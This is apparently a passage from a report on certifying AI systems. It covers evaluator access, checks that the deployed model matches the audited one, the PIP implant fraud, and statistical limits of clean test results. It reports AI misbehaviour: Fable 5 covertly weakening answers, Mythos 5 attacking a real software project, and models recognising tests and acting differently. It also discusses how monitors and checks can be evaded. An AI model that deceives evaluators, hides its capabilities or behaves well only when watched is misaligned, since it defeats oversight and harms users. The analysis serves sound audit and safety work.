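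Even evaluators with generous access can have too little time to use it well. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In under three weeks, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. But if they get more time, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version they didn't test.

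### Why developers limit access

Theft of the weights is especially dangerous, because the thief could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Smaller disclosures can also do harm. Charnock and colleagues explain that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Logs contain users' private conversations, and privacy law restricts access to some data. Test transcripts may describe how to handle a pathogen or get past a filter.

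The Frontier Model Forum concludes that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and should show that they can protect sensitive material before receiving any. It wants access to depend on the purpose of the assessment. An assessor who confirms the developer's own results may need the original test procedures and a model to repeat them on, while one who applies new methods typically needs more hands-on time with the model. The Forum also says that outside assessments complement a developer's internal safety work rather than replace it.

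Restricting information to those who need it is ordinary good security, but what a certifier can verify then depends on who decides what it needs. Suppose a developer ran two biology tests and published the better result. The certifier can confirm the published figure from the records of that test alone, but it needs the records of both tests to judge the risk, and it may not know that the other test was run.

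Casper and colleagues also question whether auditors add much to the risk of leaks. Developers regularly try to hire researchers from their competitors, so employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a rival. This argument is more persuasive for trade secrets than for weights, because few employees at a careful company can copy the weights.

### Ways to protect secrets during an examination

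On-premise review keeps sensitive material inside the developer's offices, where certifiers work on company computers under confidentiality agreements, with a record of which files they open. Casper and colleagues point to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who inspect facilities on site. On-premise review makes files hard to remove, but certifiers can still remember what they read.

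A secure computing environment lets the certifier run tests on a model without being able to copy it. In one version, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the certifier sends its analysis to the developer's servers and receives the results. In another, it develops its tests on a mock model and then submits them to run on the real one. The developer still has to check the results, because certain combinations would let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

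Brundage and colleagues want these environments to also protect the certifier's secrets, so that the developer can't see the test questions and train its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that uses specially secured chips to protect both sides' secrets, but only on small models not in commercial use.

With staged disclosure, the whole team sees summaries and a few members see the originals, so each secret reaches fewer people. A biologist might read the pathogen transcripts while a security specialist reads the plans for protecting the weights. The danger is that nobody connects their findings. For example, the biologist might rely on a filter that the security specialist found easy to disable, without either of them realizing it. A lead certifier with access to both sets of findings would reduce this risk.

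Personal data is often easier to protect. The housing office's certifier could use conversations with the names and addresses removed to check whether the assistant gave correct advice. To check whether the look-up tool opened the right tenant's file, the certifier would need a way to match records, such as a random code for each tenant.

None of this helps if the developer refuses access. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should then, like auditors in other fields, draw adverse inferences unless the developer has an adequate justification. At a minimum, the certifier should tell readers which conclusions the missing evidence affects. In its work with Anthropic, METR secured a similar right to disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

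### What to ask for first

Maurice Chiodo objects that a million documents can be as useless as none. One reason is the time it takes to read them. Five certifiers who each read 100 documents a day would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years. Language models can now search and summarise such a collection quickly, but they can't find a meeting that nobody recorded, and the certifier still has to know what to look for.

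A certifier could therefore start by asking who makes the decisions, and then ask those people about one recent release: what they read before approving it, which result worried them most, and whether anyone objected. The answers will point to particular records, which the certifier can request by name. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a similarly targeted approach, in which METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about specific parts of a risk report.

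The certifier also needs a few complete lists early on, so that it can tell what it has not yet seen. The most useful would be lists of the models in use (including those used only inside the company), the safety tests run on them (including abandoned tests), and the incidents recorded since the last examination. If the test list has 40 entries and the developer has supplied 31 reports, the certifier can ask for the other nine. It should also ask what the developer intends to withhold.

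In the housing office, the certifier might first interview the clerk who reads answers about eviction before they go out. Suppose she says that on Friday afternoons, when the queue is long, she approves them in batches without reading them. The certifier can then ask for the Friday approval logs and check the answers that went out at those times. It would have had no reason to do so if it had seen only the written procedure, which requires a clerk to read every answer.

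## Confirming that the system examined is the system in use

A certifier examines one version of a system at one time, while the public uses whatever version is running when they ask their questions. Suppose the certifier of the housing office's assistant tests it in March and finds fewer than two wrong answers in a hundred. Any of these changes could make that figure wrong by June:

- The developer updates the underlying model but keeps its name.
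- The contractor rewrites the standing instructions to shorten the answers, and the assistant stops mentioning exceptions to the tenancy rules.
- The contractor connects a different look-up tool.
- A router, which is a program that decides which model answers each request, starts sending simple-looking questions to a cheaper model.
- The company that hosts the model replaces it with a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely and so needs less memory.

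The system in use can differ from the one examined without anyone lying. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a host may substitute a smaller or compressed model to save money, but may also reroute requests because the model a customer chose is overloaded. It warns that even a subtle change such as compression could unintentionally alter a model's safety or introduce bias.

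### Disclosed routing: Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer some requests. Separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, and Anthropic informs the user. In early data this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic also offered the model underlying Fable 5 to a small group of organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

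A product name is therefore a poor way to identify what a certifier examined. Anthropic initially routed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a certificate of how well Fable 5 answers biology questions would mostly describe Opus 4.8. A certificate based on tests of Mythos 5 would cover the weights it shares with Fable 5 but not Fable 5's classifiers. The 5 per cent average is also of limited use to a particular buyer, because the housing office might never trigger the classifiers while a hospital laboratory might trigger them in most sessions. A certifier should measure the rate on the kind of requests its readers will send.

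Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it affected 0.03 per cent of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

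A certifier with an ordinary account would have had trouble noticing the safeguard. It affects about 0.03 per cent of requests, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 74 per cent chance of containing none that it affects. If the certifier had tested AI development specifically, it could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a lack of ability in the system.

### Comparing outputs through the public interface

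Cai and colleagues tested how well an outsider can detect a substitution by sending questions to a service and studying the replies. Most of the methods compare the service with a reference copy that the tester knows to be genuine.

| Method | Reported result | How a dishonest host could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's writing style | About 98% accuracy between different models and 80% between sizes of one model in earlier work; about 50%, the same as guessing, between a model and its compressed copy | Use a compressed copy |
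| Ask the model what it is | Models name their family, but give their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time | Instruct the model to give another name |
| Compare scores on standard tests | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its compressed copy 77.8% | Recognise the published questions and send them to the genuine model |
| Compare the spread of answers | Fails if a fifth of the answers come from a compressed copy | Mix genuine and substitute answers |
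| Compare output probabilities | The most sensitive method, though values vary slightly with hardware and software | Withhold the probabilities |

The comparison of answers works as follows. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the reference copy and to the service. For any two answers, let *k* be the number of positions at which they have the same token. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the reference copy, and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the service, the tester calculates

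MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E means the average and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If one model wrote all the answers, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. To see whether a larger result could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups 1,000 times and recalculates. The tester reports a substitution if at most 5 per cent of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one.

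With this threshold, the test wrongly flags an honest host about 5 per cent of the time. Cai and colleagues found that it flagged hosts at about the same rate when 20 per cent of the answers came from a compressed copy, so it was useless in that case. With smaller models, it usually missed the substitution even when every answer came from the compressed copy. The test can also flag honest hosts more often than planned, because different software can make the same model answer differently. When Cai and colleagues turned off randomness in two models' answers, the services' replies to 100 prompts still never exactly matched those of a local copy.

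Customers of a closed model also have no reference copy to compare with the service they receive. However, while a certifier has access to the model, it can record answers and output probabilities for a set of secret prompts, then compare them with the public service later. It should reserve some unused prompts for each check so that the host can't learn to recognise them.

Researchers have kept working on such tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models from 10 families and estimates the share of requests that a reseller sends to a substitute model. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses services that deliver less reasoning than the customer bought. A host could do this without replacing the model, so a certifier that reports a score should also record the reasoning setting used to produce it.

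### A fingerprint of the weights

A cryptographic hash is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file that produces the same string. A certifier can hash the weights it tested and print the result in the certificate. This takes very little work compared with the tests and does not reveal the weights.

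The hash identifies a file but does not show which file is running in the public service. To check that, someone has to recalculate the hash on the servers the public uses, preferably at a time the host did not choose. A hash also can't show how much a change matters, because saving the same weights in another format changes it as completely as retraining the model does.

The housing office's certifier would need to hash more than the weights, because the contractor can change the assistant's behaviour by rewriting one sentence of its instructions. The certificate could list separate hashes for the instructions, the filter, the routing rules and the code of the look-up tool. If one no longer matched, the certifier would know which part to examine. The tenants' files change every day, so instead of hashing them the certifier would have to test how the assistant uses them.

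### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can sign a statement of what the sealed area has loaded, using a secret key that nobody can extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to connect an audit with the answers that users later receive:

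1. The developer loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads its encrypted tests. Neither can see the other's material.
2. The sealed area runs the tests and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the tests to the result.
3. When a user sends a question, a sealed area checks that the model it has loaded matches the audited hash, and stops if it doesn't. It returns the answer with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

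A host that sent some questions to a cheaper model could not supply valid statements for those answers, however rarely it did so.

The prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion weights for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference arose because the prototype used general-purpose processors, which alone cost nearly 22 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

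Cai and colleagues measured a much smaller overhead on a graphics processor with this protection built in. With a model of similar size, the service produced 15 per cent fewer tokens per second when handling one request, but less than 3 per cent fewer when handling 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service runs. Overhead is therefore a weak objection for small models. The largest models have to run across several processors, and the protected hardware did not support this when Schnabl and colleagues wrote.

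Attestation also requires users to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack sealed areas. Attestation covers only what runs inside those areas, so it would not reveal a faulty look-up tool on another server. Tenants won't check the signatures, so the housing office's software would have to reject any answer without a valid one.

The design in *Attestable Audits* also lets a developer audit a compressed copy of a model and then serve the full model, treating the copy as an approximation. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9 per cent, though differences in the set-up account for part of the gap. A certifier should measure the difference between the two models for each finding, because a compressed model that is worse at general knowledge may also be worse at carrying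 out a cyberattack.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The host first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the user's question. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights, and a host that used a compressed copy could not produce a valid proof.

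Speed is the obstacle to using such proofs. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower, and Cai and colleagues report substantial overhead for large models. If a proof took a hundred times as long to produce as the answer, a two-second answer would need more than three minutes of extra computation.

Spot checks could make this practical. The host would keep a tamper-evident record of its answers, and the certifier would pick a few at random and ask for proofs. If 20 per cent of the answers came from a substitute, 14 random picks would have a better than 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Statistical comparison of answers fails to detect substitution at that rate. Even a complete set of proofs would show only that the host used the right weights to compute the answers. The certifier would still need to check the instructions the model received and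 what other software did with its answers.

### Which changes should void a certificate

None of these methods can show whether a change is large enough to matter. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release because of new US export controls. It restored access on 1 July under the same name, with an additional safety classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifier blocks, in over 99 per cent of cases, a bypass that Amazon researchers had found, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

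If a certifier had found in June that Fable 5 resisted misuse, that finding would probably still have held in July. A finding about how well it corrected faulty code might not have, because Opus 4.8 was by then answering more of those requests. Since a change can invalidate some findings but not others, the certifier should state beside each finding which changes would invalidate it.

The housing assistant's accuracy test should be repeated after it gets a new model, new instructions or a new look-up tool, but not after the web page changes colour. The certifier should compare each new version with the one it certified, not just with the previous one, because small increases in error can add up. If the assistant starts with an error rate of 1 per cent and each of ten updates adds 0.2 percentage points, no single update looks serious, but the rate reaches 3 per cent, above the limit of 2 per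 cent.

A rule that voids the certificate after any change would give the contractor a reason to postpone repairs or hide small changes. The parties could instead let the contractor make urgent security repairs immediately, provided it reports them the same day and the certifier retests within a week.

### The PIP breast implants

All of this assumes that the client reports its changes. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, secretly changed its certified product and kept its certificates for more than seven years afterwards.

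PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. It also examined the design file for PIP's silicone implants and issued design certificates in 2004 and 2009. The file named Nusil as the brand of gel in the implants.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that PIP showed the auditors extensive records describing the approved gel, including batch files and manufacturing instructions. TÜV maintains that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV checked PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never reported a breach of the regulations.

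From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved gel. TÜV announced its audits in advance, and PIP's employees hid the gel when they learned that an audit was coming. The company also deleted records of the gel from its purchasing database.

But PIP did not falsify its records of Nusil gel purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain the gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during their audits from November 2004 onwards.

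The French health-products agency discovered the substitution during an inspection in March 2010. The unapproved gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have them removed. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, about 30,000 women in France were affected, and more than 18,000 of them had their implants removed.

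Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. A German appeal court rejected her claim. According to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*, the court considered regular, announced inspections sufficient when nothing suggested improper practices. It also held that notified bodies did not exist to protect patients.

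Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the law. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the EU court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, which include deciding whether the certificate can remain valid. The EU court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who use the devices, but left the conditions for compensation to national law.

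This ruling could give a certifier a reason to examine less, because evidence triggers the duty to investigate, and a certifier that collects little evidence will seldom have to investigate.

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel (2021) in the same city issued the first French appeal judgment to hold TÜV liable. In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties of control, prudence and vigilance.

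The court considered the missing gel purchases an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the substitute gel only when they expected auditors. Simply asking the supplier how much gel it had delivered would also have confirmed that the implants contained something else.

TÜV argued that auditors would have needed to pick out one gel from many raw materials, then allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It considered this work justified only when there was already evidence of a problem. This is a reasonable defence for missing a small shortfall, but a year without any purchases should have prompted at least a call to the supplier. The French ruling also reduces certifiers' incentive to examine less, because it held TÜV responsible for evidence in records that its auditors said they had checked.

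TÜV also argued that the rupture rate of PIP's implants had stayed close to the average for other manufacturers, at around 0.04 per cent, until late 2009. If so, accident statistics would not have revealed the substitution for seven years.

In a parallel case decided the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) pointed to further warning signs. Auditors had noted large, recurring departures from PIP's quality system in sterilisation and complaint handling. TÜV's French subsidiary, which supplied auditors, had played these down, recommended keeping the certificate and grown steadily closer to PIP.

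The amount of compensation remained unsettled. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) had reported awards to 13 women averaging €16,555. But in May the Cour de cassation overturned a judgment that made TÜV liable for implants sold since April 2001. Its reasons were that the fraud began only in late 2002 and that the appeal court itself had found that auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The cases went to an appeal court in Lyon. TÜV stresses that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

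### Announced and unannounced checks

These rulings interpret an older law on medical devices, so a court could decide differently about AI. The auditing lesson still applies, because AI services also leave records that ought to agree. Suppose the housing assistant answers 5,000 questions a month, and the contractor pays the developer for each request to the certified model. If the monthly invoice covers only 3,000 requests, the other 2,000 answers came from somewhere else. The contractor may have stored its answers to common questions and reused them, but the certifier should ask to see the stored answers. For a developer that runs its own model, the certifier could compare the number of tokens served with the computing time used.

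Announced visits are useful for interviews and document review, since the right people will be present, but they are a poor way to confirm which system is in use. PIP's employees had to move physical materials before an audit, whereas a host can route all requests to the certified model within seconds.

Unannounced checks are easier to make on an AI system than on a factory. A certifier can open ordinary customer accounts without the host's knowledge and send new questions on any day. If a substitute is running on one day in ten, 12 checks on random days have a 72 per cent chance of hitting at least one such day, and 29 checks have a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that each check recognises the substitute, which is optimistic given the results for compressed copies. Quarterly retests like those under AIUC-1 will catch a lasting change, but a client that knows the dates can prepare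 for them.

Unannounced audits for medical devices may become rarer. *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned that an EU reform would largely abolish them. The association's members have a commercial reason to object because they sell such audits, but the PIP case supports their argument.

### Suspension and withdrawal

A certifier that finds an unreported change can suspend the certificate while it investigates, or withdraw it. TÜV suspended PIP's certificates in March 2010, as soon as the fraud was discovered, but by then thousands of women already had the implants.

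An AI system is easier to take out of use if its developer hosts it. Anthropic, for example, cut off every user of Fable 5 on the day the export controls arrived, but that was its own decision under a government order. A certifier can cancel only its own statement, and the housing assistant will keep answering tenants until the contractor or the city switches it off. The certifier should therefore notify the housing office directly as well as update its public register.

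The notice should give the last date the certifier confirmed the system's identity. Suppose the hashes matched on 10 June and the certifier discovered a substitute model on 2 September. Perhaps nobody knows when the contractor made the change, so the housing office should recheck the advice on evictions it has sent since 10 June.

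## Testing behaviour and judging what a clean result shows

In an invented example, an insurer uses an AI agent to decide 200,000 claims a month. A certifier confirms which version is running, asks experienced claims handlers to work out the right decision on each of 3,000 test claims, and then puts those claims through the agent. The agent wrongly denies none of them. This result supports a much weaker statement than "our agent never wrongly denies a claim", which is what the insurer would like to tell customers.

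### How many errors a clean test can miss

Let *p* be the true share of the agent's decisions that are wrongful denials. As with the queries to the housing assistant, a clean test of *n* random claims gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of a clean test, equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

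For 3,000 claims, the bound is 0.1 per cent. An agent with that error rate would wrongly deny an average of three claims in a test of this size, but about one test in twenty would show no errors by chance. Over a month of 200,000 claims, it would wrongly deny about 200. After a clean result, the certifier can therefore be almost sure that the agent wrongly denies fewer than 1,000 claims a month, but cannot rule out 200.

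The 95 per cent confidence means that if certifiers ran many such tests, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most one test in twenty. The 95 per cent level is a convention, and a certifier who wanted 99 per cent confidence would have to allow for about 310 wrongful denials a month on the same evidence.

If the agent wrongly denies two of the test claims, the certifier looks for the *p* at which two or fewer failures would turn up 5 per cent of the time:

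(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½*n*(*n* − 1)*p*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻² = 0.05.

With 3,000 claims, the answer is about 0.21 per cent.

| Wrongful denials among 3,000 test claims | Rate in the test | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Wrongful denials a month at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 200 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 320 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 420 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% | 700 |

To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the certifier would need about three million clean cases, which is the agent's entire workload for fifteen months. If a claims handler took ten minutes to work out the right decision on each case, checking them all would take about 300 people a year. Random testing therefore cannot show that a very rare failure is rare enough, and this limit matters most when a single failure would be a disaster.

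The bound also assumes that the certifier ran one test and reported it. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test without an error, but an insurer that commissions 14 separate tests has about an even chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. After any repair to the agent, the certifier needs to test it on new claims, since the insurer may have adjusted it to the old ones.

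### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three holds only if the test cases are independent, resemble real use and are scored correctly, and if the system behaves the same way on them as on real cases. Each of these assumptions can fail without anyone noticing.

**Independence.** Writing 3,000 different claims is expensive, so a tester might write 300 and have a language model produce ten versions of each with different names and amounts. If the agent always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the test contains only 300 independent cases. The bound rises to 1 per cent, or 2,000 wrongful denials a month. In practice, the versions will agree only partly. If each claim has *m* versions and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the test is worth roughly

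*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 claims are worth about 545, and the bound is about 1,100 wrongful denials a month.

Errors cluster in real use too. A hospital might change the layout of its invoices, causing the agent to misread the total and deny 400 claims in a week. A test that uses only older invoices can't detect this problem.

**Resemblance to real use.** The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, and found that their questions were far more diverse than machine-generated ones. A language model that invents insurance claims may produce a similarly narrow range, with every box filled in and the right receipt attached. It may leave out the sideways photographs of letters and out-of-date policy numbers that real claimants send.

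If 5 per cent of real claims are of kinds the test did not include, the clean result gives no information about those 10,000 claims a month. The agent could wrongly deny one in ten of them, adding 1,000 wrongful denials to the 200.

Drawing the test claims at random from last quarter's real ones solves most of this problem, though the sample may not represent future claims, such as those from next winter's floods. Small groups are still hard to assess. If 100 of the 3,000 claims concern flood damage, the bound for flood claims is about 3 per cent, thirty times the overall figure.

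The certifier may use a program to mark the agent's decisions. If the program detects only a share *s* of the wrongful denials, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*). If it misses half of them, a clean test is consistent with up to 400 wrongful denials a month instead of 200. The certifier can estimate *s* by mixing in known wrongful denials and counting how many the program flags. When UK AISI counted how often models cheated in its tests, it refined its automated monitor several times and checked it against examples that people had found, but still told readers to treat the counts as lower bounds.

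The answer key may also be wrong. If the certifier uses the insurer's past decisions as correct answers, an agent that repeats the insurer's wrongful denials will be marked correct. Asking two claims handlers to decide each case separately would expose some of these errors. But if the two disagree on 2 per cent of claims, the answer key isn't reliable enough to support a bound of 0.1 per cent.

### Searching for failures

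Random testing finds rare faults slowly, so certifiers also look for them deliberately. A tester might send the insurer's agent claims with handwritten receipts, conflicting dates or forty-page medical letters, and keep varying the ones that come closest to making it fail. The insurer can fix the faults this exposes but, as with AIUC-1's adversarial scenarios, the agent's failure rate on these test claims does not measure its failure rate on ordinary ones.

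The certifier can sometimes estimate that rate by adding a second measurement. If the agent wrongly denies 40 per cent of claims with handwritten receipts, and the insurer's files show that 500 such claims arrive each month, this fault alone causes about 200 wrongful denials a month. For this estimate, the certifier needs a random sample of claims with handwritten receipts as well as the ones it designed to make the agent fail.

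A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how well the testers searched. In *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed none. UK AISI called this encouraging, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. It says a key next step is finding ways to search harder for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

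Searching old records has a similar weakness. After Claude models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its test transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the scan. A scan that catches only 47 per cent of such incidents would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.47⁴) of catching all four. The four incidents also occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so a method that finds them may be less likely to find other kinds of incident.

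### Forecasting rare behaviour

A pass-or-fail count leaves out near misses. Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so the insurer's agent might approve a valid claim despite a 2 per cent chance of denying it. A certifier that ran each claim many times, or could read the model's output probabilities, could estimate this chance for every claim. If the average chance were 0.02 per cent across a representative sample, the certifier would expect about 40 wrongful denials a month, even if it had seen none in its original test.

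In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict failures that appear only when a model handles far more requests than anyone has tested. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce an undesirable response, such as help with dangerous chemistry. They found that the highest probability rose predictably with the number of queries, and used this pattern to forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

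Suppose, as a simplified example, that the riskiest claim in a batch of 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongfully denied, and the riskiest in a batch of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million claims will have a one-in-100 chance. The certifier would learn this without testing a million claims.

This method is the best alternative so far to collecting three million clean cases, but its result depends on the pattern continuing beyond the tested range, and a new type of claim could break that pattern. The certifier must also know which behaviour to look for, and the test queries must still resemble real ones. Most importantly, the forecast holds in real use only if the model behaves there as it did in the test.

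### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Researchers at MATS, a research training programme, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use almost as well as people. The models picked up on cues such as formatting and often identified what a test was for. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* adds that they tended to overestimate how likely they were to be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* examined the internal activity of 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights and found that test recognition increased predictably with size.

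UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The technical report accompanying the UK AISI publication, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), warns that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected.

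A model can consider that it may be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway, so the 96 per cent figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96 per cent of cases. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model raises the same possibility in its ordinary work. If it did so 90 per cent of the time, the thought would hardly distinguish tests from real use.

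Other published rates measure different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported a stricter measure, which counted cases where test recognition was connected to a particular choice the model made. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity found such cases in 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A certifier needs that information to know how far to discount a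 clean result.

Outsiders have struggled to tell whether a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them. Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its "most aligned" model yet, but Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception in tests came partly from recognising them. In a later UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or test recognition explains the change. Users will benefit from the improvement if it came from training, but may not if it came from test recognition.

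### Tests can also make a model look worse

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. People who worry about test recognition usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave well only while someone is testing it.

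The researchers then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct purpose moved their scores substantially in one direction, and telling them a wrong purpose moved the scores in the other. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real use.

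A certifier should try to find out what the model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it recognises that it is being tested. An insurer's AI agent might deny more valid claims than usual if it suspects a fraud-detection exercise, and approve more if it suspects a fairness audit.

A bad result still matters if the model thought the situation was unreal. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the software attack in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its human targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The advice is sound because a model that wrongly decides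 people are simulated could make the same mistake after release.

A change in behaviour also doesn't prove that a model is plotting to deceive its testers. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* proposes that models may instead be trying to please AI researchers. One piece of evidence is that models continued to suspect a test even when the researchers told them they were in real use. A developer would treat flattery and deliberate deception differently, but under either explanation the certifier's immediate problem is that the test result may not carry over to real users.

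### Models that adapt to who is asking

In August 2026, Transluce published a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues that kept the task the same and changed the apparent identity of the user. They created 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers;
- invented people at the same organisations;
- celebrities from outside AI;
- invented members of the US public.

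In the main experiment, an email address and a short memory file in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, identified the user to Claude. Claude received about 100 items per identity in each of four tasks. It had to predict whether it would act on a decision it had just made, estimate its chance of solving a hard exam question, grade an answer out of ten, or respond to a possibly harmful request. The right answers did not depend on who was asking. Zhong and colleagues compared each identity's average with the average for the invented members of the public.

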